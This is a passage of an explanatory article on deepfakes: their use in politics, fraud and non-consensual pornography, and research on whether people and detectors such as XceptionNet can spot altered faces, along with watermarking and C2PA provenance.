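John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested the awareness argument more directly in 2022. In two survey experiments, they warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings did not help people tell real videos from altered ones, but did make them more likely to think real videos were fake. This is strong evidence against relying on general warnings.

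A specific warning may work better. In early March 2022, Ukrainian officials told the public to expect a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy surrendering. One appeared about two weeks later. According to WUSF's *As tech evolves, deepfakes will become even harder to spot* (2022), hackers briefly got it onto Ukrainian television and a broadcaster's website. Zelenskyy quickly posted a denial, and the fake had little apparent effect. But the video was also poorly made, and few politicians' denials get that much public attention.

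### Faked statements by politicians

The method behind the Zelenskyy video is unknown. In the best-known early example, a public service announcement that BuzzFeed released in April 2018, Barack Obama appears to insult Trump. Obama's mouth followed the comedian Jordan Peele's, so the video was in effect a reenactment, but BuzzFeed made it with FakeApp, a face-swap program. Scientific American's *Clicks, Lies and Videotape* reports that making it took 56 hours and the help of a professional video editor.

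For several years, forgers who wanted to embarrass politicians had more success with cruder methods. In July 2018 a television host spliced new questions into a real interview with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, then a candidate for Congress, so that she seemed to flub the answers. The video drew 3.4 million views within a week, according to Scientific American. In 2019 a slowed-down video made House Speaker Nancy Pelosi appear impaired and drew more than 2.5 million views on Facebook. Farid described it as "a pretty low tech fake" in CBS News' *Doctored Nancy Pelosi video highlights threat of "deepfake" tech*. Neither video used reenactment, face swapping or AI generation.

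When AI did enter campaigns, the most worrying cases were often audio. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. In January 2024, phone calls using a clone of Joe Biden's voice discouraged New Hampshire voters from voting in the primary. Bilton had feared this kind of synthetic speech in 2017.

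Studies of the 2024 elections found much less damage than many people expected. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world, found no deceptive intent in half of them, and judged that the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, and found no evidence that they changed the results. That doesn't prove they had no effect, because a small shift in votes is very hard to trace to one video.

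By 2026, AI-generated material had become an ordinary part of American campaigns. Spending to promote AI-generated ads was more than 3,000 times the 2024 level, according to a count by the journalism institute Poynter cited in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026). The $187 million includes ads that used AI only as a harmless substitute for stock footage, so it doesn't measure spending on deception.

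Fortune (October 2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and that over 70% of them didn't disclose it. One ad showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue. That video was most likely generated entirely with AI, but this is a guess. The fear that campaigns would show politicians saying things they never said has come true, though nobody has shown that such videos decided an election.

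### Live impersonation

In 2016 people imagined forgers taking over a live speech. The documented cases of live impersonation have been on video calls, where the audience is small and the impostor can choose the victim.

In the most famous case, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about US$25 million in early 2024 after a video conference with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Hong Kong police said they believed the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance and added synthetic voices. If so, the meeting was a recording presented as a live call. Exactly how the fraudsters altered the faces is not publicly known.

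In September 2024 an impostor posing as Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister, spoke to US Senator Ben Cardin on a video call. This time the two did converse, and Cardin ended the call when the questions became suspicious. The method is again unknown. The next month Hong Kong police announced the arrest of 27 people over a romance fraud worth about US$46 million. The group used deepfakes to appear as attractive women on video calls, which fits a live face swap better than reenactment.

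A face swap also suits live impersonation better, because the head movements, gaze and background come from the impostor's own camera. Face2Face keeps those from the old recording. Live impersonation has become a real problem, but probably not through anything like Face2Face.

Some frauds use only a voice. *What is a deepfake?* describes how the head of a British energy firm paid nearly £200,000 after a phone call from someone who sounded like his German superior. The company's insurers believed the voice was a deepfake, but the evidence was unclear.

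### Use by non-experts

In 2017, Radiolab tested how easy it was to forge a video. Its staff first tried to make George W. Bush tell Obama a joke, but the synthetic voices sounded bad. Two graduate students at the University of Southern California couldn't alter the faces because Obama too often appeared from the side and the lighting was wrong. The staff then succeeded with a simpler clip of Obama facing the camera. The reporter served as the source actor, and only a few words of the audio were changed. The result unsettled the staff, but they had needed a speech company and a university laboratory to make it.

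Bilton's prediction nevertheless came true quickly. FakeApp appeared in January 2018, a year after his article, and let people without programming skills make face swaps. Today's generators need only a photograph or a written instruction.

In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% as non-consensual pornography. On the pornographic sites it studied, all the people targeted were women. Coverage of Face2Face had concentrated on presidents and largely missed this use. These videos put a woman's face on a pornographic performer, which requires a face swap, so Face2Face could not have made them.

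The political and sexual uses also overlap. In 2018 someone circulated a pornographic face swap of the Indian investigative journalist Rana Ayyub to try to discredit her. Later, "nudify" apps, which use AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked, brought the abuse into schools. In a 2025 survey by the child-protection organisation Thorn, one in eight Americans aged 13 to 20 said they knew someone who had been targeted with deepfake nudes. This harm came early and is well documented. It does not depend on anyone being deceived, so public awareness that images can be faked offers victims little protection.

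### General loss of trust

Jon Klein, a former president of CNN's American channel, voiced the broadest fear, which is also the hardest to test. He told Radiolab that such tools pushed society toward a point "where no one believes anything".

In 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published some of the best evidence. They showed versions of BuzzFeed's Obama video to about 2,000 people in Britain. Excerpts that left out the explanation didn't deceive more people than the full video did, but they left more people unsure what to believe. That uncertainty was associated with lower trust in news on social media. Vaccari and Chadwick measured reactions just after one video, so their study can't show whether the effect lasts.

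Long-term surveys don't settle the matter. Gallup found that 32% of Americans trusted the mass media a great deal or a fair amount in 2016, and 28% in 2025. But trust had been falling since the 1970s, and it rose to 45% in 2018, just as deepfakes became widely known. Politics clearly affects this number a great deal, and any effect of fake video is hard to see.

False accusations of fakery are easier to document. In August 2024 Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at Kamala Harris's rally in Detroit was AI-generated, but other photographs, videos and thousands of witnesses confirmed that the crowd was there. A similar claim about a recording of a private conversation would be harder to refute, because there is usually no such evidence to check it against.

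## Can people or software tell that a face has been altered this way?

When Thies mentioned the planned doctoral project on fake videos to FAU in 2016, there was little data for training a detector, which is software that labels an image or video as real or altered. The best detectors are neural networks that learn from thousands of labelled examples. The Nimble Challenge, an official 2017 benchmark from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had 2,520 manipulated images but only 23 manipulated videos.

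Face2Face could supply the missing examples, but someone had to pick frames by hand. Andreas Rössler of the Technical University of Munich (TUM), working with Thies, Nießner and others, automated that step and ran the system on 1,004 YouTube videos, many of which showed newsreaders. The resulting dataset, FaceForensics (2018), contains more than 500,000 altered frames.

Google and DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped fund the project. DARPA's MediFor (media forensics) programme paid for research on software that automatically checks images and video for signs of manipulation. NIST ran the programme's tests, including the Nimble Challenge.

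A detector's accuracy depends heavily on how many examples it is trained on. In the 2019 follow-up, *FaceForensics++*, a detector trained on 10 Face2Face videos was right 54% of the time on heavily compressed images, barely better than guessing. Training on 300 videos raised that to 86%.

### The first tests

In 2018 Rössler's team showed 14 master's and doctoral students in computer science small face images for three seconds each. Half were real and half came from Face2Face. The students were right 68.7% of the time on uncompressed images, 62.0% with light compression and 50.0% with heavy compression, the same as guessing. The 50.0% figure comes from only 20 images per student.

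The best detector was XceptionNet, a neural network first trained to classify everyday photographs. It scored 99.9%, 98.1% and 87.8% at the same three levels. The students had seen smaller images, but when the team shrank the network's images to the same size, it still scored 99.4%, 96.2% and 84.6%.

Compression makes altered faces harder to detect because it discards fine detail. H.264, a format that many video sites use, describes small blocks of the picture as mixtures of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. The team used settings 23 and 40. The step doubles every six settings, so rounding at 40 is about $2^{17/6} \approx 7$ times as coarse as at 23. A faint pattern of strength 20 becomes 18 when the step is 9, but 0 when the step is 64. Many traces of editing are faint patterns, such as a slight difference in noise between the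 redrawn skin and the rest of the frame. One detector using hand-designed statistics of neighbouring pixels fell from 99.4% to 58.2%.

The team also used its data to improve the fakes. It ran Face2Face with the same video as source and target, so that the real frame showed what the fake should have looked like. An autoencoder trained on these pairs then repaired the fakes, mostly around the chin, cheeks and nose. The students now classified only 60.6% of uncompressed images correctly, while XceptionNet's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.2%. But the team had first retrained XceptionNet on the repaired fakes, so the experiment did not show whether an existing detector could catch improved fakes.

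### Four methods and a larger test

*FaceForensics++* applied four methods to 1,000 YouTube videos and produced over 1.8 million altered images. Face2Face and NeuralTextures are reenactment methods, though NeuralTextures changed only the mouth region in this dataset. The other two methods swap faces. DeepFakes does this with an autoencoder, and FaceSwap uses ordinary computer graphics.

The study had 204 participants, mostly computer science students. Each judged 60 images, half of them real, after seeing every image for two, four or six seconds. Overall, they were right 68.7% of the time without compression, 66.6% with light compression and 58.7% with heavy compression. The time limit made no significant difference, but the type of fake did. The table gives the share of images that participants called fake.

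| Type of image | No compression | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 21.8% | 24.6% | 37.9% |
| Face2Face | 49.6% | 50.2% | 43.9% |
| NeuralTextures | 32.3% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| DeepFakes | 77.6% | 78.2% | 73.2% |
| FaceSwap | 76.1% | 74.8% | 64.3% |

Participants did somewhat better than guessing on the Face2Face images. They called 49.6% of them fake, compared with only 21.8% of real images, so they must have noticed something in many of the Face2Face images. In a test with equal numbers of each, their rates would give an accuracy of about 64% without compression and 53% with heavy compression. That is close to what the 14 students managed.

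Rössler and his co-authors explain that reenactment is harder to spot than a face swap because the person stays the same, so the meaning of the picture doesn't change much. The use of still images probably also made Face2Face harder to spot, since a mouth that jumps between frames looks normal in any one of them.

Some flaws are visible to someone who knows where to look. In *Exploiting Visual Artifacts to Expose Deepfakes and Face Manipulations*, Matern, Riess and Stamminger (2019) used simple visual errors left by face tracking and editing to detect both deepfakes and Face2Face manipulations. Their methods reached an AUC of up to 0.866, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real image.

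XceptionNet again did better than people, with accuracies of 99.3%, 95.7% and 81.0% on the four methods together. This was partly because the team used Face2Face's own face tracker to find the face and cut out the area around it, so the network didn't have to process the whole picture. Without this step, accuracy was 82.0%, 74.8% and 70.5%.

### The hidden benchmark and the 78% figure

*FaceForensics++* also introduced a public benchmark with hidden answers. In an early version of the paper, with three manipulation methods and 700 test images, XceptionNet scored 78.3%. In the final version, with NeuralTextures added and 1,000 images, it scored 70.1%.

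The team deliberately made these images harder to classify by resizing and compressing the videos in ways that did not match the training data, then picking a difficult frame from each by hand. In the final version, the detector also called an image fake whenever it failed to find the face. It recognised 86.9% of the Face2Face images but only 52.4% of the real ones, so its main error was calling real images fake.

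TUM's press release *Spotting fake videos with artificial intelligence* (2019) compares 78% for the software with about 50% for people looking at highly compressed videos. The two figures appear to come from different tests. The 50% matches the result for 14 students shown heavily compressed Face2Face images in 2018, and the 78% matches the early hidden benchmark, which had three kinds of fake and varying compression. A fairer comparison for heavy compression is 58.7% for people and 81.0% for XceptionNet, both from the final 2019 paper. The software did outperform people, and on the 2018 images its lead was larger than the press release suggests. The release also says the software outperforms experienced experts, but the only human result it gives is for non-experts.

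### Fakes from outside the training data

All these scores are now dated. They measure how well a detector recognised fakes from 2018 and 2019 after training on fakes made in the same way. Recognising fakes made by other methods, called generalisation, is much harder.

A detector learns whatever separates the fake videos in its training data from the real ones. *Can a World Model Predict a Deepfake Video?* (Gupta, Mandloi and colleagues, 2026) lists compression traces, the fingerprints of particular generators and biases in how researchers collected the videos. A detector that relies on these may work perfectly on one dataset and fail on the next. The FaceForensics researchers knew of this problem early. Thies's project list, *Digital Multi-Media Forensics*, includes ForensicTransfer, a method for adapting detectors to new kinds of forgery.

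FaceForensics++ is still a standard training set, which makes it possible to follow the same detectors from older fakes to newer ones. Gupta and colleagues report results on Celeb-DF v2, a 2020 collection of celebrity face swaps, and on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of suspected fakes from the internet. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested detectors on 271 real clips of people speaking and 2,420 clips from seven recent video generators. Between them, the two papers give AUC scores on all three collections for three detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++:

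| Detector | Celeb-DF v2 | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | DF26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics Adapter | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Effort | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| FSFM | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

Gupta and colleagues instead used a network that had learned to predict how natural video continues, expecting altered videos to be harder to predict. Their detector, also trained on FaceForensics++, scored 0.91 on Celeb-DF v2 but only 0.66 on Deepfake-Eval-2024.

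The nine detectors in DF26 scored between 0.44 and 0.70. On clips from the commercial generator Grok Imagine, Effort scored 0.14, which means it usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real videos. DF26 is a severe test for these detectors because its fakes are entirely synthetic, with no boundary between an altered face and an original background. The results show that a good score on altered faces is weak evidence of how well a detector will do on fully generated video, but they don't show that these detectors would miss a Face2Face video. In the other direction, *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) found that detectors that did well on general generated video dropped to an AUC of around 0.5 on face datasets.

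*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses videos closer to what a journalist might face. It collected 1,072 real and 964 fake videos that social media users or visitors to a checking service had flagged as suspicious, including face swaps and videos with altered lip movements. Three freely available video detectors that had scored between 0.87 and 0.96 on their original test data scored between 0.50 and 0.63 on this collection. The best commercial detector was right 78% of the time. People had often submitted the videos because they couldn't tell whether they were real, so the collection is probably harder to judge than an ordinary sample of online video.

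Retraining a detector on newer data can help, but not reliably. Chandra and colleagues retrained one detector on part of their collection and raised its AUC from 0.63 to 0.82. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on clips from one generator, HunyuanVideo, and its average score rose from 0.76 to 0.82. When they retrained it on clips from another generator, LTX, instead, the average fell to 0.72.

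Heavy compression also still makes detection harder. In *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), detectors trained on FaceForensics++ scored about 0.82 on a closely related dataset with light compression and about 0.64 with heavy compression.

### How well people do now

Shykula and colleagues also tested people, mostly students at technical universities, on silent five-second clips. They recognised 52.6% of the DF26 fakes and wrongly called 24.0% of the real clips fake, which, as in the 2019 study, is only slightly better than guessing. Of the clips that LTX had generated from a real first frame, they called only 25.2% fake, about the same as for real video. These clips were among the easier ones for several detectors, so people and software don't fail on the same fakes.

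In the same study, participants recognised 94% of the reenactment clips made with LivePortrait in one older collection and 77% in another, but only 44% of the clips made with InSwapper, a face-swapping program. In 2019, face swaps had been easier to recognise than reenactments. The moving clips may have exposed unnatural motion that the still images used in 2019 could not show, and face swaps have also improved. Some of these figures rest on about 50 answers, and LivePortrait works differently from Face2Face, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

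Detection rates vary widely with the choice of fakes, so a score from one set of videos can't stand in for another. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people were right about 76% of the time, and were as confident about deepfakes as about real videos although they judged the deepfakes less accurately. The 110 participants in *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) improved from 63.3% to 68.0% when they judged videos again after corrective feedback, but still overestimated their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), people beat the automated detectors, with an AUC of 0.93. They rarely mistook real videos for fakes, but they missed about 29% of the fakes.

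### When fakes are rare

Most tests contain roughly as many fakes as real videos. A platform that checks every upload faces a very different mix. The best retrained video detector in Chandra and colleagues' study missed 35% of fakes and wrongly flagged 17% of real videos. Suppose that 1 video in 1,000 is fake and that these error rates stay the same. Then

$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.65 \times 0.001}{0.65 \times 0.001 + 0.17 \times 0.999} \approx 0.0038.$$

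If 100 out of 100,000 videos are fake, the detector catches 65 of them and flags about 16,980 real videos, so only about 1 in 260 flagged videos is fake. Even with a detector that caught 99% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of real videos, about 91% of the flagged videos would be real.

The same detector is more useful to someone who already has reason to suspect a video. If half of the videos a newsroom checks are fake, about 79% of those the detector flags will be fake. That is enough to justify investigating further, but not enough to publish an accusation.

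### Watermarks and proof of origin

In 2019 Thies and colleagues named watermarking and proof of origin as alternatives to spotting fakes by their flaws. A watermark can be a hidden signal that a generator adds to its output, as Google's video generator Veo does with SynthID. Finding the signal is good evidence that a video is synthetic, but a video without it may still be synthetic, because other generators may not add one and someone who runs an open-source model can leave it out. Visible marks are no more dependable, since the commercial clips in DF26, made through a paid service in March 2026, had none.

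Provenance is a verifiable record of a recording's origin and edits. The main standard is C2PA, from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, and its records are called Content Credentials. A camera or editing program computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later alters the face in the video, the signed fingerprint no longer matches the file.

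A valid provenance record shows which device or program signed the file and what edits it recorded. It can't show that the scene was real, since someone could point a signing camera at a screen playing a fake. Its reliability also depends on the camera's security. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image the camera had not taken.

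The standard also doesn't help much with the footage that Face2Face used. An old political speech on YouTube usually has no signed record, and neither does an altered copy, so viewers can't tell them apart by checking for one. A broadcaster could sign its archive now, but the signature would only show that a file hasn't changed since the day it was signed.

Adoption of signed provenance records is still patchy in 2026. Some cameras and phones, including Google's Pixel 10, sign their pictures, and several AI companies attach Content Credentials to their generators' output. The records often disappear or stay hidden once someone posts the file. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers it was synthetic, and they had to open the description to see this. A California law is due to require large platforms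 to show such records from January 2027.
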